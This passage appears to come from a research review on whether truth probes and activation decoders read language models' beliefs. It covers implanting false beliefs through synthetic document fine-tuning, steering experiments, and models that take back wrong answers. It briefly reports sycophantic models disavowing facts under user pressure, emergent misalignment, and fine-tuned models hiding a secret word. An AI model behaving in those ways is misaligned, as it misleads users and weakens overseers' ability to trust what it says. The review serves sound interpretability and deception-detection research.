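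These experiments are good evidence that hidden states carry a little information about what a particular model can recall. They don't show that the model believes the right answer, because a sign that retrieval is going well is closer to confidence than to a belief about the subject of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests a target, refusal, on which a model's own states should do better. The model itself produces the refusal, so its late hidden states must encode whether it will refuse.

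### What the text alone can predict

A text encoder or a count of words is a stricter comparison than another language model because it shows how much a probe could have learned from the wording. Villuri and colleagues found that simple features of the text predicted errors in written conclusions as well as probes did, or better. Choo and colleagues used three baselines of this kind, though their probes classified requests rather than the truth of statements.

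On the main test, a classifier that counted single words and word pairs got all three properties of a request right 83.3% of the time, and one that used the sentence encoder E5 did so 84.1%. A third classifier, which counted letter sequences as well as words and word pairs, did best, and the probes beat it by only 6.5 to 8.8 points.

Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title makes it seem necessary to look up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On this set, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58.2% and 62.3%, so they are still fairly easy to mislead. The baselines' accuracy fell to between 35.9% and 38.6%. The probes' advantage over the best baseline grew to about 20 to 24 points, so they must use something beyond the surface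 cues that the baselines detect.

Whatever the probes use is not specific to one model. Choo and colleagues tested models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and the probes' accuracy differed between models by only 2.3 points on the main test and 4.1 on the misleading requests. All four models may have understood the requests, but a probe on Llama could have labelled requests to Mistral just as well as a probe on Mistral.

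### Decoders that have knowledge of their own

Some researchers replace the linear probe with a second language model, or decoder, which takes hidden states as part of its input and answers questions about them in words. Unlike a linear probe, which starts with no knowledge of the world, a decoder has usually been trained on as much text as the model under study. It could therefore work out what text produced the hidden states and then answer from what it learned in its own training.

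In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of decoder on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts a single hidden state into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer questions about the hidden states for a whole passage. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the decoder and the model under study, the trained decoder was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that read the original text was also right 64% of the time.

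The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and it often did so word for word. When ordinary Llama answered from these reconstructions, it matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six kinds of question. The decoder could therefore have succeeded by recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught models facts about 72 invented people. In one version, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In another, they shuffled the facts, so he came from France and liked skiing. They gave the taught model only the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the decoder about his country and tastes.

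The trained decoder named the right country for 72% of people in the version with plausible facts, but only 3% in the shuffled one. In the shuffled version, 94% of the decoder's answers matched the original, plausible country, so it was evidently basing them on people's names. When the names, countries and foods were all made up, the decoder got nothing right, although the model trained on those facts could correctly complete sentences about 50% to 92% of them, depending on the type of fact.

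These failures don't prove that the decoder ignored facts in the hidden states. A model that reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may not retrieve the country. In a related experiment with made-up people, a linear probe identified between 18% and 38% of the facts, with at most ten possible answers for each type. The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers taught the decoder about made-up people and gave it hidden states from a model that had never encountered those people. A faithful decoder should have got nothing right, but this one was right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact.

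Decoders can also recover information they didn't learn in training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million varied examples. They tested one on versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The decoder had never trained on hidden states from these versions, and the prompts didn't contain the word. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The decoder couldn't have learned the secret in its own training, since the secret existed only in the fine-tuned models. The secret may be unusually easy to find, though, because it shapes so much of what those models write.

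A comparison with text alone also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained decoders to describe hidden states fully enough for another model to reconstruct them. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text. The improvement may reflect knowledge that Qwen couldn't express, but the decoder, itself a further-trained Qwen3-8B, may also have helped interpret clues in the text. The text did contain such clues, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, read only the text and was much more accurate than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions.

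Hidden states seem to help most when the answer isn't in the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that three tools based on hidden states were no better than reading the transcript for predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The same kinds of tool did help discover what a model had learned from narrow fine-tuning.

Finally, a model might describe its own states better than other models can simply because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, it already works in its own format, whereas another model needs a translation. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's states, it got none of the currency questions right, while a Llama decoder got 79%. But *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds a component to decoders that translates between models. With it, a Llama decoder described Qwen3-4B's states slightly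 better than the corresponding Qwen3-4B decoder did.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of a surplus make partly different predictions about probes trained on the same truth labels but with different inputs.

| Explanation | The model's own states | Another model's states | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has knowledge it doesn't express | Accurate | As accurate on facts both models learned, but worse on facts only this model learned | Poor on facts that the wording doesn't give away |
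| The probe combines clues itself | Accurate | About as accurate if the other model represents the same clues | Nearly as accurate if the clues are in the wording |
| The probe detects truth, whatever the model believes | Accurate | As accurate, or more so if the other model has learned more | Accurate only if true and false statements differ in wording |
| Researchers read the answers badly | About as accurate as a better reading of this model's outputs | No particular prediction | No particular prediction |

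The best test would use arbitrary facts that only one model has learned. Researchers could take two identical copies of a model, teach one shuffled facts about invented people, and train a probe on each copy to recognise true statements about some of those people. They would then test both probes on statements about the others. Neither the probe on the untaught copy nor a text encoder should do better than guessing. If the probe on the taught copy did much better, its information would have to come from what that copy had learned. Because the facts are shuffled, the probe would also have few clues to combine. The result still wouldn't distinguish unexpressed knowledge from truth detection, because the taught copy could contain the information a truth detector needs without holding the statement true.

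## Whether the probe follows the model into error

A belief reader and a truth detector should classify a statement the same way when the model is right about it, so researchers need statements that the model is wrong about to tell the two apart. Suppose a model has learned from unreliable web pages that a certain town is in Austria, when it is in Slovenia. A belief reader should classify "The town is in Austria" as true, and a truth detector should classify it as false.

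Suppose a model has true beliefs about 900 statements and false beliefs about another 100. Two probes each classify 895 of the 1,000 statements correctly. The table shows how many of each probe's classifications match the model's beliefs.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's belief is true (900) | 890 | 805 |
| Model's belief is false (100) | 95 | 10 |

A probe is right when it agrees with a true belief or disagrees with a false one. Probe A agrees with 890 true beliefs and disagrees with 5 false ones, while Probe B agrees with 805 and disagrees with 90, so each is right 895 times. But Probe A repeats 95 of the model's 100 errors, and Probe B repeats only 10.

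The test also has to include falsehoods that the model rejects, such as "The town is in Peru". Otherwise, a probe that classified every sentence as true would seem to be reading the model's belief about Austria.

### Finding out what the model believes

To use the table, we have to know which falsehoods the model believes, and a wrong answer isn't enough to establish this. The model may have guessed, it may have reached the right verdict internally but failed to output it, or it may have said something it didn't believe. Suppose 100 wrong yes-or-no answers consist of 40 false beliefs and 60 guesses. A probe that read beliefs perfectly would agree with the model on the 40, but it would have no belief to read on the other 60. If we forced it to choose, it would agree with about 30 of the guesses, and a researcher who took all 100 answers for beliefs would conclude that it had misread about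 30 of them. If the 60 were lies instead, the same probe would agree with only 40 of the 100 answers.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps to exclude guesses. The filter in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* keeps questions that the model consistently answers correctly. Researchers could collect errors instead by keeping questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. But a consistent error doesn't guarantee a false belief. Qwen3-0.6B always answered "yes" in the logic test, which showed a bias towards that word rather than 600 false beliefs about logic.

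A model's behavior after it answers provides further evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on ordinary true and false statements, then applied to a model's own answers. The scores seemed to reflect whether the model believed an answer, which could differ from whether the answer was correct, and they helped predict whether the model would retract it. This suggests that when probes did poorly on model-written statements in Servedio and colleagues' study, some of their apparent mistakes may have been accurate readings of mistaken beliefs.

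*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fitted a probe after the model's first answer and left it unchanged while the user kept talking. The probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept. But by then the conversation contained that answer, so the probe might have been detecting which answer the text favoured.

### Training a model on a falsehood

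Researchers can try to create false beliefs in a model instead of searching for them. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat a falsehood as fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to test how deeply models take in such claims.

To teach a model a false claim, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, and then revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The model learned to predict the text, much as in its original training, and nobody instructed it to defend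 the claim. In the main experiments, each model learned one of 24 false claims.

The researchers tested whether a model held the claim it was trained on by giving it tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. They asked the model trained on it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

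They also tested whether the models would keep to their claims when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Most of the trained models kept to their claims, and some tried to persuade the other model. Having a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer (up to about 1,200 tokens) about the claims it had learned also made little difference.

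For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the claims into the system prompts of models that had not been trained on them, using the most convincing of 20 versions. These models used the claims in most of the indirect tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Editing the model's weights directly, without training on documents, mostly failed even on the indirect tasks.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. We can't cleanly test a probe on such a model, because we can't say whether a probe that reads beliefs should classify the claim as true or false.

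Even the successful cases don't give us direct access to a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that, after training a model on a falsehood, researchers must check whether the model believes it with the same methods they would use for any other belief. The model might be playing a role, or might hold the claim only in some contexts. But we do know that the model asserts that cakes bake at 450°F because the training caused it to, and we can compare it with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the documents.

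### How probes classify the implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on each edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claim. They tested each probe on the implanted claim and the fact it replaced. They counted the probe as following the model only if it classified the implanted claim as true and the fact as false.

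The probe usually followed the model into error for every kind of claim except the most blatantly false. A probe trained on truth labels can therefore reproduce a model's errors, provided the labels it learned from don't contradict what the model believes. This is the best evidence so far that some truth probes read something close to belief.

But claims that the model had only read in a system prompt also passed this test. The probe usually classified them as true, even though many of the prompted models gave them up under pressure. The prompt may have created a temporary belief, or the probe may detect what is true according to the text at hand. Either way, following the model into error doesn't show that a probe distinguishes a settled belief from an assumption adopted for one conversation.

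Slocum and colleagues also trained a more demanding probe, which they call adversarial. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The training labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false, so they contradicted any false beliefs the model had acquired.

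| Kind of claim | Example | Ordinary probe calls it true | Adversarial probe calls it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
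| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Much less often | Yes |

The most relevant claims here are the subtle falsehoods, which the ordinary probe tends to classify as true, as the model does. The adversarial probe classifies them as false and is therefore more accurate. If the models do believe these claims, the more accurate probe is the worse measure of their beliefs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two probes read models of different sizes.

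Slocum and colleagues caution against concluding that the adversarial probe found a hidden disbelief that the behavioural tests missed. When they examined what the probe relied on, they found signals related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have used this difference. Including true implanted claims stopped the probe from treating everything synthetic as false, but might not have removed every such clue. A probe could therefore correctly classify a claim that the model wrongly believes by detecting a trace of how the model acquired the belief.

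### Later experiments

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, read hidden states without training on truth labels. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words it points towards. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while Qwen3-8B processed a response based on a false claim.

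In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a claim than when it didn't. In models trained on documents asserting a particular false claim, they became rare for that claim but remained common for other false claims. The false-belief test requires this comparison. The lens was never trained on truth labels, so such training can't explain why its readings changed along with the model's behaviour.

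Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 claims, it acted on new claims without attributing them to the prompt in 86% of simple tests, up from 9% for the original model. The lens again showed few signs of disbelief. But the model gave up its claims more readily under pressure than models trained on one claim each, so a low count of words like "false" doesn't show that a belief is firm.

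Claims about events after the end of the training data had been the easiest to implant from documents, but they were among the hardest to implant this way. The model had no information about these events and tended to cite the prompt as its source. Further training that penalised such citations raised the scores, but it also rewarded the behaviour the researchers were using as evidence of belief.

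Measurements from before training also matter. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports on a mean-difference probe applied to smaller Llama 3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the probe's score for a false claim about baking from 0.09 to 0.47, and for the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location from 0.40 to 0.94. A third claim, about the discovery of a new dwarf planet, already scored 0.85 before training, so its final score of 0.94 would, on its own, overstate the effect of training.

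The training also made the probe worse at separating truths from falsehoods in general. The gap between its average scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so false documents aren't the only possible cause. A falsehood may score higher partly because of this general decline, which is another reason to test the probe on falsehoods that the model still rejects.

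### Errors the model only acts out

A probe that reads a model's beliefs should score a falsehood as true when the model believes it, but not when the model is only pretending to. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with falsehoods that people once accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

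Training on a character's answers raised the scores for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the models defended those beliefs just 14% of the time. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In a model with emergent misalignment, by contrast, the scores for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider range of false claims, this model defended 56% and used 82% in later reasoning.

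The probe's scores didn't always match the model's behaviour. A more intensive form of character training led Llama to defend 62% of its character's false beliefs, slightly more than the misaligned model's rate, but raised the probe's scores by only 0.12. The ordinary role-playing models were more willing to defend individual statements that the probe scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.21.

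In those models, the old falsehoods scored 0.43 on average, well above the average for false statements, even though the models were only weakly committed to them. If the probe responds partly to how plausible a claim sounds, a plausible falsehood could be mistaken for one the model believes, and a modest rise in its score would be hard to interpret.

### Wrong answers from learned associations

Models also make systematic errors that no researcher has planted. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) distinguishes associated hallucinations, which draw on something the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated ones, which don't. In an associated hallucination, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because its training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. An unassociated hallucination could be the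 claim that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing useful, was born in Portland.

Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. To classify the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

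They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUCs of these probes and of two simpler predictors.

| Predictor | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
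| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The hidden states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a more distinct cluster. The probes were trained with labels marking answers like "Chicago" as wrong, but the hidden states gave them little basis for distinguishing such answers from correct ones.

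The model had similar trouble learning the difference. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. A probe that read beliefs would also treat "Chicago" much like a correct answer if the model believed it, so the results are compatible with both belief and recall. But several features of the experiment favour recall. The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, which suggests that much of what the probes detected was familiarity. The sorting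 method also selected associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers, so some of the overlap was to be expected. Cheang and colleagues addressed this by disturbing the hidden states directly, and found that this still affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways.

They also did not test whether the model believed its associated errors. A model that completes the sentence with "Chicago" might still answer "Honolulu" when asked directly where Obama was born. Researchers could apply Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests, for instance by asking which presidents came from Illinois or by challenging the model's answer. They could also give the probe two complete statements, one saying Obama was born in Chicago and the other saying Honolulu. A probe that detects recall might score both highly, because both would prompt the model to recall a lot about Obama, whereas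 a probe that reads beliefs should accept only the statement the model holds true.

### Common misconceptions

A popular myth can distinguish a belief reader from a truth detector only if the model believes the myth. If the model rejects it, both should classify it as false. *TruthfulQA* (2021) collected questions that invite such myths and found, for example, that GPT-3 would answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack. But a given model may not share a belief that is common among people. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models whether 50 such myths were true, and the models accepted fewer of them than people do.

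The opposite mistake is possible too. A probe might detect how widely people hold a belief, a possibility that *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also raises. Such a probe would classify a popular myth as true whether or not the model accepted it.

Another problem is that the style of TruthfulQA's answers can give away which ones are true. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.731, apparently because the true answers tend to be longer and more cautious. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached only 0.311, apparently because the false answers' confident tone raised their scores.

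Such cues are hard to remove by rewriting the answers. *Judging by the Cover* had a language model write false answers phrased as denials, and had to warn it that denying a myth usually produces a true statement. For example, "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" is phrased as a denial but is true.

A probe's overall score on TruthfulQA therefore reveals little about whether it follows the model into error. In a sound test, researchers would find out which myths the model accepts by asking about them in several wordings and challenging some of its answers. They would then compare the probe's scores for those myths with its scores for equally popular, similarly worded myths that the model rejects. If the probe reads beliefs, it should score the accepted myths higher, even though all the myths are false.

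### A probe that is always right

A perfectly accurate probe would fail this test, because it would never make the model's errors. It would classify the claim about Roman concrete as false even if the model used the claim in its work and defended it in an argument.

A probe that scores perfectly on ordinary facts could still be reading the model's beliefs, because the model may have no false beliefs about those facts. To test this, researchers could implant plausible falsehoods, confirm from the model's behaviour that it had accepted them, and apply the probe again without retraining it. If the probe reads beliefs, it should label the falsehoods as true, and its accuracy should drop. If it still got everything right, it would be tracking the truth of those claims rather than the model's beliefs about them.

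A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may get its extra correct verdicts on questions where the model was guessing. The false-belief test can't settle how to interpret those verdicts, because the model had no false belief for the probe to follow.

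## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that repeats all of a model's mistakes could be reading a state that the model doesn't use, and such a state would not be a belief. To test whether the model uses the state, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

### Two versions of the condition

Harding's version of the use condition requires the model to perform its task using the information its hidden states carry about a property. The test is to remove that information, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without the information that the subject is singular, the two should move towards 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, that change wouldn't show that it had been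 using information about number.

Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a property, so Harding wants the information removed for every plausible way of decoding it. In practice, this means training several probes for the property and checking that removing the information makes all of them less certain. Probes for other properties should give about the same readings as before.

Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as a belief only if the model uses it as one. In one of their examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on that state. Such effects are harder to predict than those involving grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on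 what else the model is doing. For example, a deceptive model and an honest one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

### How a state in use could accompany a wrong answer

The probe's greater accuracy is a problem for both versions. If the model relies on the state that the probe reads, why does it answer wrongly when the probe is right?

The state might guide other outputs. A model could name the wrong maker of the Volvo B58 and still send someone who needs spare parts to a Volvo dealer. It would be using the right information in the second task but not the first.

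Other influences might also outweigh the state. Suppose a user asserts something false and asks the model to confirm it. The state lowers the logit margin for "yes" by 1, but a tendency to agree with users raises it by 2.5. The margin is then 1.5, so the model answers "yes" even though the state affected the margin. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, describes models that state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then disavow it once a user states the opposite belief. In ten of eleven open models, Noël traced this behaviour to part of a single weight matrix. In such cases an auditor could find the right answer without a probe by asking the neutral question.

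The state that a probe reads might form too late to affect the answer. Information flows only forward through a text, so a hidden state at the end of "Hartford" can't have influenced the model's choice of "Hartford". The trivia probe of Orgad and colleagues read such a state, so it might have detected a judgment that the model made about its answer after writing it. That judgment could affect only what the model wrote next.

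Alternatively, the model might not use the state the probe reads. In that case, the probe has found a by-product of the model's processing, and its correct verdicts on questions the model gets wrong are not the model's beliefs.

Harding's tests don't work well on questions that only the probe gets right. The removal test works best on questions the model answers correctly, since a wrong answer can't get much worse. When the model answers wrongly, Harding would correct the state, as in the "waltzes" example. But here the probe already reads the correct label from the state, so there is nothing to correct. Researchers have to look for smaller effects, such as a change in the logit margin that leaves the answer the same.

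### How an intervention works

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and its average is (3, 1) for statements known to be true and (1, 1) for statements known to be false. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction *v* = (2, 0). If a new statement has the state (3, 4), subtracting *v* gives (1, 4), whose first number is typical of a false statement. Researchers put this changed state back into the model, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the new output. This method, called steering, generally replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + *αv* or *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change.

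They should then repeat the experiment with an unrelated direction of the same length, such as (0, 2), because any large enough change can disturb a model's output. If steering along *v* changes 30 answers out of 100 and steering along random directions changes 25, *v* has little special influence. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* reports that directions built by subtracting hidden states for reality from hidden states for an alternative situation had about as much effect as matched random directions.

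Steering towards "true" should also make the model accept more statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's forecaster reverses the uncle's tips. If a probe reversed a model's beliefs in the same way, steering towards "true" would make the model reject more statements. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements were true while shifting its hidden states along a truth direction. Steering towards "true" made the model more likely to call false statements true.

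*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, was the first well-known paper to connect steering with surplus accuracy. They found that probes were much more accurate than a model's own answers on TruthfulQA. They then steered the model by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with truth. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model gave more truthful answers without any further training, which suggested that it already had knowledge that its answers had not reflected.

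However, TruthfulQA is a poor test of this idea, because a direction fitted to its answers may partly represent the cautious, denying style of the true ones. Steering along that direction would then make the model hedge and deny more, and the benchmark would count many of those answers as true. Better scores would show that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model already had the right answers.

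### A model that takes back its answers

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* provides better evidence of a state that a model uses after a wrong answer. The researchers asked three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then put the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, to see whether it would take the answer back.

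The models usually didn't withdraw their wrong answers. On questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama withdrew 26% of its wrong answers, Qwen 11% and Olmo 13%. On questions that named a celebrity's parent and asked for a child, Llama withdrew 15%, Qwen 3% and Olmo 2%.

The truth probe, trained on 2,400 answers to unrelated questions, seemed to follow the model's judgment of an answer more than whether the answer was correct. The probe's scores helped predict whether the model would withdraw an answer. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted this barely better than chance (AUCs of 0.51 to 0.53).

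To test whether this judgment affected what the model wrote, the researchers steered the hidden states only at the answer's last token. The published rates imply these counts for Llama on the birthplace questions, with 601 wrong and 601 correct answers.

| | Wrong answers withdrawn | Correct answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 155 (26%) | 17 (3%) |
| Steering towards "wrong" | 557 (93%) | 523 (87%) |
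| Steering towards "right" | 4 (1%) | 0 |

Steering towards "wrong" made Llama withdraw nearly all its answers, including the correct ones. Such steering is useless for improving the model, but the result is what we would expect if the model relies on the state. The researchers applied the same steering to every answer, and a model that uses the state should act on it even when it marks a correct answer as wrong.

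The experiment did not include random directions of the same length. A random push seems unlikely to make a model write that its answer is wrong, and the opposite push seems even less likely to prevent this. Still, steering can produce text that only looks like the expected behaviour. Steering with a direction built from Llama's own withdrawals made the model appear to withdraw more answers, but in about 57% of these cases it had only continued the name into a phrase such as "[name]'s friend" or "[name]'s son".

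Steering along the truth direction might also have affected withdrawals only by changing whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after the answer 74% of the time, so it could not withdraw it. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and steering towards "right" raised it to 99%. The researchers therefore added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue. This alone raised the share of wrong answers withdrawn from 26% to 57%. Steering still had a large effect with "is" added, raising the share to 97% when towards "wrong" and lowering it to 32% when towards "right".

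They also traced how the steered state reached the later words. Attention combines a weight for how much each earlier token contributes with a list of numbers, called a value vector, for what it contributes. Copying only the steered value vectors into an unsteered Llama raised its rate of withdrawing wrong answers from 57% to 98%, while copying the most affected weights raised it only to 59%. So later words seem to depend much more on what the model has recorded about the answer than on how much weight attention gives it.

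A smaller experiment with school mathematics shows why a comparison direction matters. The researchers took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and steered the model near its first mistake in each. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right final answer in 38% of them, but steering towards "right" also did so in 18%. Some of the improvement evidently came simply from disturbing the calculation.

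The study shows that a model can use a state that marks an answer as wrong even though it has just written that answer. The state comes too late to prevent the mistake but in time to affect the next words. Llama's answers to the separate questions contradicted every wrong answer in the test, yet the state that governed withdrawal usually marked those wrong answers as right. The state and the probe that read it were therefore less accurate than Llama's answers to the separate questions, so this isn't a case of surplus accuracy.

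### From one statement to the next

Beliefs also affect other beliefs. Someone who believes that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there should conclude that New York's days are shortest in December. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested whether truth directions have this kind of effect. The researchers gave Llama2-13b some premises followed by a conclusion, shifted the hidden states for the premises towards "false" along a truth direction, and measured where the conclusion then fell along the same direction.

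The probability the probe assigned fell for conclusions that followed from the premises and rose for conclusions that contradicted them, by at most about ten percentage points. The researchers conclude that the directions are one cause of the model's inferences, presumably among several. They measured the effect with a probe, so the result shows that one internal state influences another, but not that the change affects the model's written answer.

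The size of the effect depended on how the researchers found the direction. They compared logistic regression, which fits a linear probe to labels, with the difference between averages and a method similar to CCS. In the smaller Llama2-7b, logistic regression probes were the most accurate on these science questions, at 93% to 96%, while the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" was right 80% of the time. But when the researchers steered the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction had the weakest effect of the three. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in size. Logistic regression uses any information that helps predict the labels, and some of that information may not affect the rest of the model's processing.

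The probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. Replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated statements shifted the readings. The average shift was 0.7 to 1.2 times as large as the effect of the real premises for probes trained without premises, and roughly half as large for probes trained with them. The model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" also shifted, by about 0.9 times the effect of the real premises. If irrelevant text changes what a model accepts, the readings of a probe that accurately tracks its beliefs should change too.

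### Four requirements together

Use is one of four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. All four come in degrees. Coherence means, for instance, that a model with high credence in "Paris is in France" should have low credence in "Paris is not in France", and that rewording a statement shouldn't change its credence. Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.

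Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four together with linear probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that held across subjects. Coherence was the weakest result and was only moderate across the models. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that they support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

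Moderate coherence is a bigger problem for the claim that a probe's surplus accuracy reflects the model's beliefs than for the general claim that models have beliefs. A system can have many beliefs and still be somewhat inconsistent, as people are. But if a probe contradicts the model's answer to a question, and rewording the question would change the probe's output, that output is weak evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote.

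### Why successful steering is not enough

A direction can also meet the accuracy requirement for one reason and the use requirement for another. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The model answers "yes" when the first is positive and "no" when it is negative, and it ignores the second, which reflects the statement's style. On the training statements, style happens to predict truth better than the first number does, so the probe learns to add the first number to twice the second.

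Suppose a true statement has the state (−1, 1). The model answers "no" because the first number is negative. The probe's score is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so it classifies the statement as true, and this is one of the cases the probe gets right and the model gets wrong. Steering the state by adding twice the probe's weights, 2 × (1, 2), changes it to (1, 5), and the model answers "yes". Steering corrected the answer by making the first number positive. The probe was right because of the second number, which the model never used, so the correction doesn't show that the model knew the answer all along.

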